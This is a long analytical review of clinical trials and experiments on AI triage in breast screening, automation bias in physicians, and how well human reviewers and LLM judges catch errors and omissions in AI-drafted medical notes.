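AITIC, a paired trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to real use. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. It covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine breast screening. Every examination went through two strategies in parallel, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara scored its risk from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 were classed as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

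The gate closed 19,917 examinations, or 64%. Standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228. Together they found 252, which break down as follows:

| Cancers found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| The AI strategy only | 54 |
| Standard reading only, in examinations the gate had closed | 11 |
| Standard reading only, in examinations the gate had passed | 13 |

The gate missed 11 of the 252 known cancers, and the readers missed 13 of the 241 it passed. Even perfect readers could therefore have found no more than 241 (95.6%), and the actual readers found 228 (90.5%). Standard reading found only 78.6%, although it had no gate to limit it.

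The strategy with the lower ceiling found more cancer because ordinary double reading fell far below its own ceiling. Of the 241 cancers that passed the gate, the standard readers found 187 (78%) and the AI-supported readers found 228 (95%). By the product rule, the AI-supported readers needed to find more than 82% of these cancers to beat standard reading. They found 41 more than the standard readers did on the same examinations, while the gate lost 11.

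The trial can't show why the readers who saw only the examinations the AI selected did so much better. They had the AI's help with each examination, they had far fewer examinations to read, and those examinations included about 21 known cancers per 1,000 instead of eight. The AI's help seems likely to account for much of the difference, but it could be provided without withholding any examinations from readers.

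To isolate the gate's effect, the trial would have needed a third strategy, in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. That might have found up to 239 cancers, the 228 plus the 11 in the closed examinations. Compared with that strategy, the gate reduced the number of cancers found by up to 11 rather than increasing it, and saved nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed. Some health services would accept that exchange, especially if they could spend the time on other patients.

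The results also varied by type of examination. About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. Nine of the 11 gate misses were in this group. Detection in this group was about the same under both strategies, so nearly all of the net gain came from ordinary mammograms.

The AI strategy recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, instead of 4.8%. This relative increase of 14.8% exceeded the trial's 5% limit, so the strategy failed its test of non-inferiority on recalls. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a news report by Allegretto, says it passed, which the figures don't support. Roughly 190 more women without cancer had the worry and inconvenience of a recall, while 30 more cancers were found, some of which may never have caused harm. Detection of carcinoma in situ, which has not spread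 into surrounding tissue, rose by 35%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 10%.

The number of cancers that both strategies missed is unknown, and this uncertainty affects the gate most. Only the standard readers, working without AI, looked at the closed examinations. If they found 78% of the cancers there, as they did elsewhere, the 11 they found mean there were about 14. But OncoDaily describes most of the 11 as subtle. If the readers found only half of the cancers in the closed examinations, the gate withheld 22, and the ceiling drops from 96% to about 92%.

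Researchers can't determine which strategy was better in this design by counting later cancers. If standard reading found a cancer that the AI strategy had missed, doctors treated it, so it could not appear during follow-up and count against the AI strategy. Researchers could still use follow-up to help assess the gate, by counting later cancers in women whose examinations had scored 7 or less.

### A randomised trial with a reader for every woman

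MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this difficulty by using a separate group of women for each strategy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 105,900 women screened in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

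The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). Under the trial's preset criterion, the AI strategy was non-inferior if its rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. The data were compatible with a rate between 35% lower and 18% higher, so the AI strategy met this criterion.

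The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction. A difference of 11 cancers between two groups of about 53,000 could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the absolute difference between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

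The trial found higher sensitivity in the AI group, where screening detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), than in the control group, where it detected 262 of 355 (73.8%). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening round or might never have caused trouble. Detecting them raises sensitivity calculated this way in either case, so the increase is weaker evidence of benefit than a clear fall in interval cancers would be.

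Randomised trials are still the best evidence that AI can safely reduce the amount of human reading in breast screening. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) give them the most weight across the field. They found larger and more precise gains in non-randomised studies, as one would expect if differences between the groups were inflating the results.

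But at least one radiologist read every case in MASAI, so the trial doesn't test software that closes cases unread. Gommers told ecancer that AI-supported screening "still requires at least one human radiologist to perform the screen reading". If the software gave a woman with cancer a low score, one radiologist read her scan in MASAI instead of two, and none did in AITIC. The two trials used the same generation of the software, since Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies MASAI's program as Transpara 1.7.0. They differed in what happened after a low score, which is reflected in how much reading fell, by 44% in MASAI and by 64% in AITIC.

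Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported mammography. A region can cite MASAI to justify this if at least one radiologist still reads every examination, but it would need other evidence to close low-risk examinations that no radiologist has read.

Getting that evidence would take a very large trial. The known gate misses in AITIC came to 0.35 per 1,000 women. If every such cancer later surfaced as an interval cancer, a trial could compare AI-supported reading of all scans with the same reading of only those a gate let through. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.35 per 1,000 over MASAI's control rate, it would need roughly 250,000 women in each group, nearly five times as many as MASAI had. A non-inferiority trial could be smaller, but the choice of margin would be very important.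 MASAI's 20% margin equalled 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a gate that missed cancers at AITIC's rate would be right at the limit of what that margin allows.

Researchers' interest in closing cases unread predates the current generation of AI. *MAVARIC*, a randomised trial of automated help with reading cervical smears, aimed in part to check how reliable the machine's "no further review" label would be if nobody read the slides that received it.

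### Designs in which AI can only add cases

AI can also look for disease after the human readers have finished. It then can't prevent the readers from seeing a case, so the product rule's ceiling doesn't apply.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested this in north-east Scotland with 10,889 women, in a study called GEMINI. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them saw the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the software recommended one, a panel of senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas outlined.

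The software sent the panel 1,345 examinations. The panel recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer, which was invasive in seven. Routine reading had found another 106 cancers. The panel dismissed most of the other flags quickly, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same feature unchanged. Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less.

A fault in such a system does much less damage than a fault in a gate. In GEMINI, a software timeout kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the program could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. The usual readers still read all of these women's images. A gate needs an explicit rule for images the AI does not read, and if the rule sends them to a person, as in Scottish eye screening, the gate saves less time.

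By itself, the extra check increased reading by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated also having the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman needed no recall. That would have cut reading by up to 31% overall while still detecting the 11 extra cancers and all 106 found by routine reading. Every woman would still have had one human reader. However, it is far from certain that first readers would work just as carefully, as the calculation assumes, if they knew that software would often be the only check on them.

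Vendor staff are among this study's authors too, though the university and health service team did its analysis in a workspace the vendor couldn't access. Follow-up for interval cancers isn't available yet, so it's unknown how many cancers both the readers and the software missed.

A much larger German study, PRAIM, used a similar safety net. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. If a radiologist using it judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

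The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say all 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be a slight overestimate, since each woman also had a second reader who might have spotted some of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations the software had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Because the study was not randomised, it is hard to be sure that the adjustment fully corrected for this.

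### What would happen if nobody read the "normal" pile

PRAIM also contains some of the best data on the cases an AI gate would withhold from radiologists. The software tagged 57% of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the tagged examinations had been closed unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination, so if both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours for each cancer found. They also recalled about 95 women with tagged examinations for each cancer, compared with seven in the AI group as a whole.

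These figures support a gate more strongly than the headline comparison does. Most of the gain in detection came from the safety net, which would work just as well if people still read everything. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably decide that finding one more cancer is not worth 170 hours of their time and 95 recalls.

However, 20 is a minimum. The radiologists could see the tag, and they read tagged examinations quickly, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, reading without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

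The tag may have made the radiologists less attentive, but there are other explanations. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group. Interval cancers should give a better count of the cancers everyone missed, but Eisemann and colleagues expected those results only after two to three years of follow-up.

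Even a few missed cancers can matter if they are aggressive. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, adding software to two human readers increased detection, recalls and the number of cases that needed discussion. The cancers the software missed included four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. The human readers caught all four, but three had low AI scores. If the software had decided which mammograms people read, with a threshold above those scores, nobody would have seen those three.

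### Moving the threshold

Lowering a gate's threshold recovers some missed disease, but the number of extra readings this requires varies a great deal. Park and colleagues repeated their simulation with thresholds that targeted 99.5% sensitivity instead of 99%. For retinopathy, the loss of sensitivity shrank from about three percentage points to about one, while the share of images that specialists had to read rose only from 7–8% to 8–9%. That is very roughly eight extra readings per recovered case.

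For macular degeneration, the same change brought little benefit for the extra reading it required. Specialists would have read 18–22% of the images instead of 14–17%, or some 250 to 300 more. The remaining loss was statistically significant, which means that at least six of the eight diseased images still wouldn't have reached a specialist, and the extra readings would have recovered two cases at most. Some of these images showed damage that the software wasn't built to recognise, and it can score such an image so low that no practical threshold would catch it.

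With a less sensitive threshold, the software in GEMINI would have sent the panel 896 examinations instead of 1,345 and found ten of the 11 extra cancers. That is about 90 reviews for each of those ten cancers, whereas finding the eleventh took another 449.

Developers sometimes choose a threshold by how many examinations fall below it, rather than by how many misses they are willing to accept. In PRAIM, they set the "normal" threshold so that the software would tag an average of 60% of examinations as normal. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom that used a score chosen in advance to exclude about half of the examinations. A manager then knows how much reading the software will save, but has to find out separately how much disease it will miss.

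A threshold can also give different results in later use than it did when the developers chose it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software in the background at two London screening services, without affecting patients' care. They had set its threshold with data from 2016. In 2023 the software flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

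The equipment may have contributed. In the older data, the software had flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those from the same company's previous model. The problem was milder in GEMINI, where the software flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software before the study began, but there wasn't time to do so and get the necessary approvals.

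In London, the threshold was too cautious, and the excess flags were obvious within two weeks. A threshold that wasn't cautious enough would be harder to notice, because the software would send fewer cases to the readers, which a busy department might welcome, and the missed cancers could take up to three years to appear. Checking sensitivity directly wouldn't help much at first. At the study's average rate, the 3,678 examinations before the change would have contained about 29 cancers, too few to distinguish software that catches 95% of them from software that catches 85%.

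Ciurescu and colleagues found that the accuracy of mammography AI varies so much between studies that a programme can't rely on the average and has to test the software on its own patients first. De Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the mammography machines and their software during GEMINI, because these can alter the AI's performance. That was feasible for a study of about seven months, but a permanent screening service has to replace its machines eventually.

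## Experiments on people who check AI output

In the Spanish screening trial, radiologists working without AI missed far more cancers than the AI filter that decides which scans reach a radiologist. The weak point may therefore be the reviewer. If so, sending reviewers more cases or fuller information would achieve little.

Experiments can help separate the two explanations, because the researchers know which cases contain errors and what each reviewer could see.

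### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, or to stop looking for problems because the system has raised none. AHRQ links the bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. It also points out the irony that hospitals often buy AI tools to lighten clinicians' work, but the work gets lighter only if clinicians check the output less carefully than they would have done the work themselves.

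The evidence predates current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites mammogram studies in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In an older study of electrocardiograms, correct advice made physicians more accurate, but occasional wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without any. In principle, the physicians in these studies could have checked the advice against the mammogram or electrocardiogram.

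Following a system's advice can be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. A physician who is right 75% of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 96% of the time. But it is hard to notice when the system is no longer that accurate.

### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether physicians would notice malfunctions in a diagnostic AI. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, looked at two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. They could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

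The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. But the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that they got worse in four blocks of ten recordings. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a hypothetical physician who is right 75% of the time unaided and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| Block | AI recommendations that were right | Expected disagreements with the AI | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
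|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 4.5 of 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 | 0% |

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so an accuracy of 58% means that participants followed 42% of them.

The participants had the information they needed to judge each recording. Half of them gave an answer before the AI's recommendation appeared, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, answers given after seeing the recommendation were less accurate than those first answers, so some participants must have changed correct answers to wrong ones.

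In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with pictures of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so it is unclear how much of the low score came from the mismatch and how much from the bad advice. However, participants who answered first had the same mismatched material for both answers, so the mismatch alone can't explain why their second answers were worse.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the table, the AI's error rate quadruples between the first and second blocks, but the hypothetical physician would disagree with it only once or twice more in ten recordings, which may be why so few participants noticed. The procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe gave no feedback on whether an answer was right, so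 a participant could explain an extra disagreement as their own mistake.

That explanation was reasonable given what they had heard about the AI. If the hypothetical physician believes the 96% figure, they should conclude that the AI is right in about 89% of disagreements. By the second block, the true share was 33%. The participants had enough information to judge the heart sounds but not the system, and the one figure they had was badly out of date, so this was not purely a case of inattention.

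Feedback might help reviewers, but perhaps less than one would hope. The main finding of *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) is that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### Making the reviewer decide first

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they can rely on the system. Usually, the reviewer must record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The hope is that the reviewer will then treat that answer as a second opinion, whereas someone who sees it first may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

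Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. In the last block, participants who decided first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and a difference of little more than one recording per person, this is too little evidence to conclude that deciding first is harmful. But the experiment doesn't support a hospital's expectation that deciding first will protect patients from a failing system.

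One reason may be that cognitive forcing makes reviewers form their own opinion but doesn't tell them what to do when the AI disagrees. The participants who decided first grew less confident in their initial answers, although those answers weren't getting significantly worse. Their confidence had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI didn't drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

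A single physician can't learn much from one or two extra disagreements, but the first answers could still be useful to a hospital. If it pooled the answers of 24 physicians like the one in the table, it would expect disagreements to rise from 72 in the first 240 readings to 108 in the next 240, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

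The experiment also shows that successful review is hard to define. Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards: the physician and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the physician alone. No block of the experiment met both. In the first block, the participants reduced the accuracy of a system that was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they improved on the AI but would have done better without it.

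### Second readers with the whole image

In experiments on mammograms, reviewers also see all the evidence in the image. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw each woman's images with boxes that either another radiologist or a commercial AI program had drawn around suspicious areas. They could accept or delete these boxes and add their own.

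With each breast counted separately, the first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of the readings. The second readers found it in 20 of these, or 38%. They also cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. But they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, so the net gain was only seven more cancers detected.

Inattention does not explain all 32 of the cancers that both readers missed. A biopsy can confirm a tumour that barely shows on a mammogram, so a rested reader with plenty of time might also have missed some of these cancers.

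When the first reading was wrong, these radiologists' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the AI had made it as if a colleague had, mainly because they were more willing to dismiss the AI's false alarms. Telling them who had made the first reading also helped, though it added little information and took almost no effort. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they were told, compared with 13.6% when they weren't.

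But suspicion of the AI didn't make the workflow safer. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, even though the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. An employee of the program's maker co-wrote the study, but the result doesn't seem to favor the program.

### When errors are rare

The experiments on heart sounds and mammograms contained far more errors than reviewers would normally see. In the mammogram study, 39% of the women had cancer and a quarter of the first readings were wrong. Reviewers would probably do worse in routine work, because people are more likely to miss targets that are rare. Evans and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in breast screening.

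People who check AI output are looking for errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of review capacity, Naito (2026) argues that reviewers then check less and miss a disproportionate share of the remaining errors. Most of the direct evidence for this effect comes from visual search, so its size is less certain when people check written text.

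An improved AI can be safer overall even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an AI makes errors in 100 of 1,000 drafts and the reviewer catches 60 of them, so 40 get through. An improved version makes only ten errors, and the reviewer, who has come to expect none, catches two, so eight get through. A manager who had measured the catch rate on the old version would expect the reviewer to catch six and only four to get through.

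### Drafts that read well

When an AI drafts a document, the evidence that would reveal an error is often outside the text, in the patient's chart, a recording or the doctor's memory. Errors are also harder to spot because, as Naito notes, people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, and language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model, and the analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

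Both rates are uncertain because the numbers are small, but the gap between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. Yesil doesn't say whether the doctors could see the full record. A doctor who knew the child could notice an invented symptom without the record. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the draft replaces it with an ordinary medical phrase. For example, "RA" means room air in a note about oxygen levels, but it can also mean rheumatoid arthritis or right atrium. A doctor may have no reason to check the expansion unless the original abbreviation appears next to it.

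None of the discrepancies left in the final medical records was rated as seriously consequential, so the trial is better evidence about what doctors overlook than about harm. It also shows that counting edits is a poor way to measure review, because doctors changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

In a 2025 study of messages in primary care, Biro and colleagues planted factual mistakes and omissions in AI-drafted replies to patients. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Fox and colleagues don't mention whether the physicians could open the patients' charts. Without the charts, some of the errors may have been impossible to find.

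When the reviewer's catch rate is this low, raising it helps much more than improving the gate. If a gate sends 900 of 1,000 harmful drafts to a reviewer who catches 30% of them, the workflow catches 270. A perfect gate would raise the total to 300, while doubling the reviewer's catch rate would raise it to 540.

Reviewers can do much better on some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often makes mistakes that look odd on the page, such as a word that sounds right but makes no sense in the sentence. This may partly explain why reviewers found so many of them.

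Editing can also remove correct information. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by Song, Park and colleagues, six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote notes on 50 patients both by hand and by editing an AI draft. The physicians' edits lowered the drafts' average completeness rating from 4.34 to 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the trade journal JUCM, but the handwritten notes were rated lower still, at 4.03.

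### Finding what a text leaves out

Omissions are common in AI-written medical notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, left relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in those audits.

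Someone who rereads a note can notice a contradiction or an implausible dose, but not a missing allergy, as with the amoxicillin requests described earlier. Occasionally another part of the note reveals an omission, as when a diagnosis refers to an examination finding recorded nowhere else. In the notes that Fox and colleagues studied, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. If any of the other facts were left out, a reader could not tell from the text alone.

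A reviewer with access to the recording or the chart can find an omission, but only by starting from the source, listing what matters there, and looking for each item in the note. The natural method is to take each sentence of the note and look for support in the source, which exposes invented and altered statements but misses facts the note leaves out.

Fox and colleagues tested this with AI judges, language models that read a consultation's transcript and the resulting note and flag problems. They considered using clinicians' own notes from two public collections as the standard of completeness, but all 98 notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts. In one collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. They therefore built 500 pairs of notes, each with one corrected version and one that contained a single known error. The error was a removed fact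 in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

Fox and colleagues then measured how often a judge scored the flawed version lower than the correct one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple judge designs, the result was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Every judge had the full transcript and, being a program, could not get tired or bored. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a judge can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare.

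In practice, a judge sees one note, without a correct version to compare it with. The table shows how often several designs flagged notes that had an omission and how often they flagged correct notes.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accuracy and completeness, average of eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Gives a yes-or-no verdict on both, eight attempts | 42.3% | 32.1% |
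| A judge already in commercial use, with an added instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Lists about 62 facts from the transcript and flags any gap | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Lists and grades the facts, and flags a note only if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts within one prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the remedies failed. Asking explicitly about completeness, changing the form of the answer and combining several attempts mainly changed how readily the judges flagged anything. Fox and colleagues also had an optimisation program rewrite the prompts, but the improvements disappeared on consultations the program hadn't used.

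The two methods at the bottom of the table work better because they replace the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin. Listing the facts isn't enough by itself, as the fourth row shows, because even a good note leaves out many minor details. Averaging the results doesn't work well either. One missing allergy hardly changes an average over about 38 facts, so the judge has to act on the individual fact.

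Even the best method missed the omission in almost two-thirds of the notes that had one. It did worst when the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere, catching four of 57 such cases. Other models may do better. A judge from a second model family, given one of the simple prompts, flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of correct ones. Most of the judges also could not reason before they answered. Letting a plain judge reason first improved its ranking of the pairs, but it still did worse than checking fact by fact.

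If a clinic had clinicians recheck only the notes that such a judge flags, their review would depend on an automated filter with a sensitivity of 37% for omissions.

People seem to have a different weakness. Biro's physicians missed omissions about as often as factual errors, so they weren't especially bad at noticing missing information. The contrast with Fox and colleagues' results is only suggestive, because their study included no human comparison and the two studies used different texts.

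### How much better information would help

In the experiments with heart sounds and mammograms, more evidence about the individual case wouldn't have helped reviewers much, since they already had the recording or the image. They lacked a reason to look again at a particular answer. The easiest improvements to what reviewers see would give them that reason: the system's recent error rate, the source of an earlier reading, or the original abbreviation beside its expansion. Only showing the source of an earlier reading has support from these experiments, and its effect was modest.

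Reviewers need the source to find omissions, and a pointer to the relevant passage may help even more. The graded fact-checking method in Fox and colleagues' study gives the missing fact and the transcript passage where it occurs. A clinician can check that in seconds, whereas an unexplained low score would require them to review the whole consultation. But the pointers cover only the omissions the software has found. To catch the rest, someone still has to read the source and check its contents against the note, which takes time.

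Reviewers have little time because the AI is usually there to save it. Physicians in the South Korean study took a median of 32 seconds to produce a note with an AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The tasks differ, but these figures show how much review by a clinician can vary. A small Japanese trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found that reviewing and editing an AI draft of a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch. The data were also compatible with the AI workflow taking half a minute longer, and referral letters did take longer with the AI.

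Naito expresses the constraint as an inequality in which the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. Sixty drafts take four and a half hours at 4.5 minutes each, but 32 minutes at 32 seconds each. A clinic that allows half an hour a day for 60 drafts therefore has time only for the quicker kind of review, whatever its policy requires and however much of the record is on the screen.

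Evidence from ordinary work at patent offices suggests that review is weaker when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on experienced examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After promotion they had access to the same records as before, but they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

None of these experiments included cases that a gate had withheld, so their results don't weaken the limit that a gate imposes. Whether to improve the review or the gate first depends on the workflow. A clinic whose doctors catch 30% of the errors in drafted messages should give them more time and better pointers before trying to improve a gate with a sensitivity of 90%. A screening programme with excellent readers may gain more from improving the gate.

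## Records of clinical AI in routine use

Experiments on reviewers usually involve a few dozen people and errors that researchers have planted. Records of AI in routine use cover real patients, ordinary workloads and staff's usual habits. For many products there is little other evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could find registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the US regulator had cleared. Three had been tested on patient outcomes such as death or readmission.

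The contents of the records depend on how a hospital uses the software. Poursoltan and colleagues describe silent deployment, in which the software runs but staff never see its output. Patients receive their usual care, so researchers can compare the output with what was really wrong with them. Once clinicians start using the output, the hospital collects their edits and overrides. If the software acts first, the hospital learns mainly from the cases that staff check afterwards. A hospital can therefore best count a gate's misses before it switches the gate on.

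### A second look at skin lesions the AI would discharge

At a hospital dermatology department in north-west England, a program called DERM assesses photographs of skin lesions that GPs suspect are cancer. If DERM flags a lesion as possibly needing attention, the patient goes straight to a clinic appointment with a dermatologist. If it recommends discharge or can't assess the image, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely first.

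In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions, starting in November 2024. The program sent 711 straight to the clinic, and dermatologists reviewed the other 519 remotely.

| Path of the 519 reviewed lesions | Number |
|---|---|
| Image unsuitable for the AI | 208 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis | 311 |
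| – reviewer discharged the patient | 231 |
| – reviewer called the patient in | 80 |
| Biopsies among those 80 | 35 |
| Cancers the AI had classified as benign | 4 |

Without the review, the hospital would have discharged all four patients with cancer. Three had basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads, and one had squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. Four in 311 is about one in 78, but with so few cancers the true rate could be from about one in 285 to one in 30.

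Four is also a minimum, because the reviewers discharged 231 lesions without a biopsy and Earnshaw and colleagues report no later follow-up of those patients. If a dermatologist looked at a photograph of a cancer and agreed with the AI that it was harmless, the study's figures include no error by either.

The review of skin lesions took about 78 remote readings, 20 clinic appointments and nine biopsies for each cancer it caught. If a remote reading takes five minutes, the readings took about six and a half hours per cancer. Radiologists in the German mammography study spent about 170 hours per cancer on examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The skin lesion review looks like a much better use of clinicians' time, even with the appointments added, although delaying treatment does less harm for most basal cell carcinomas than for many breast cancers.

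Removing the review would also cut the number of remote readings by only 60%, because somebody would still have to look at the 208 lesions whose images the AI couldn't assess.

The benefits of the AI are just as easy to overstate. The hospital discharged 274 lesions without a clinic appointment, which Earnshaw and colleagues describe as appointments saved by the AI. But a dermatologist approved those discharges, and only 231 of them are in the table. The other 43 apparently involved images the AI couldn't assess, so the saving there came from a dermatologist looking at a photograph. To find out how much the AI added, the hospital would have to compare this arrangement with remote review of every photograph without AI.

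The study's headline result is a sensitivity of 95.3% for the AI and 88.5% for dermatologists. Both figures cover only the 353 lesions that doctors biopsied, so they leave out any cancer that was not biopsied. As Earnshaw and colleagues point out, the AI's figure does not measure how many cancers it would miss if it worked alone. The published rates imply about 148 cancers among the biopsied lesions, seven of which the AI diagnosed as something other than cancer.

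The dermatologists' percentage also understates their performance, because it is based on the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy request. A dermatologist who wrote "probably a harmless mole" but ordered a biopsy counts as having missed the cancer, even though the patient got the right diagnosis.

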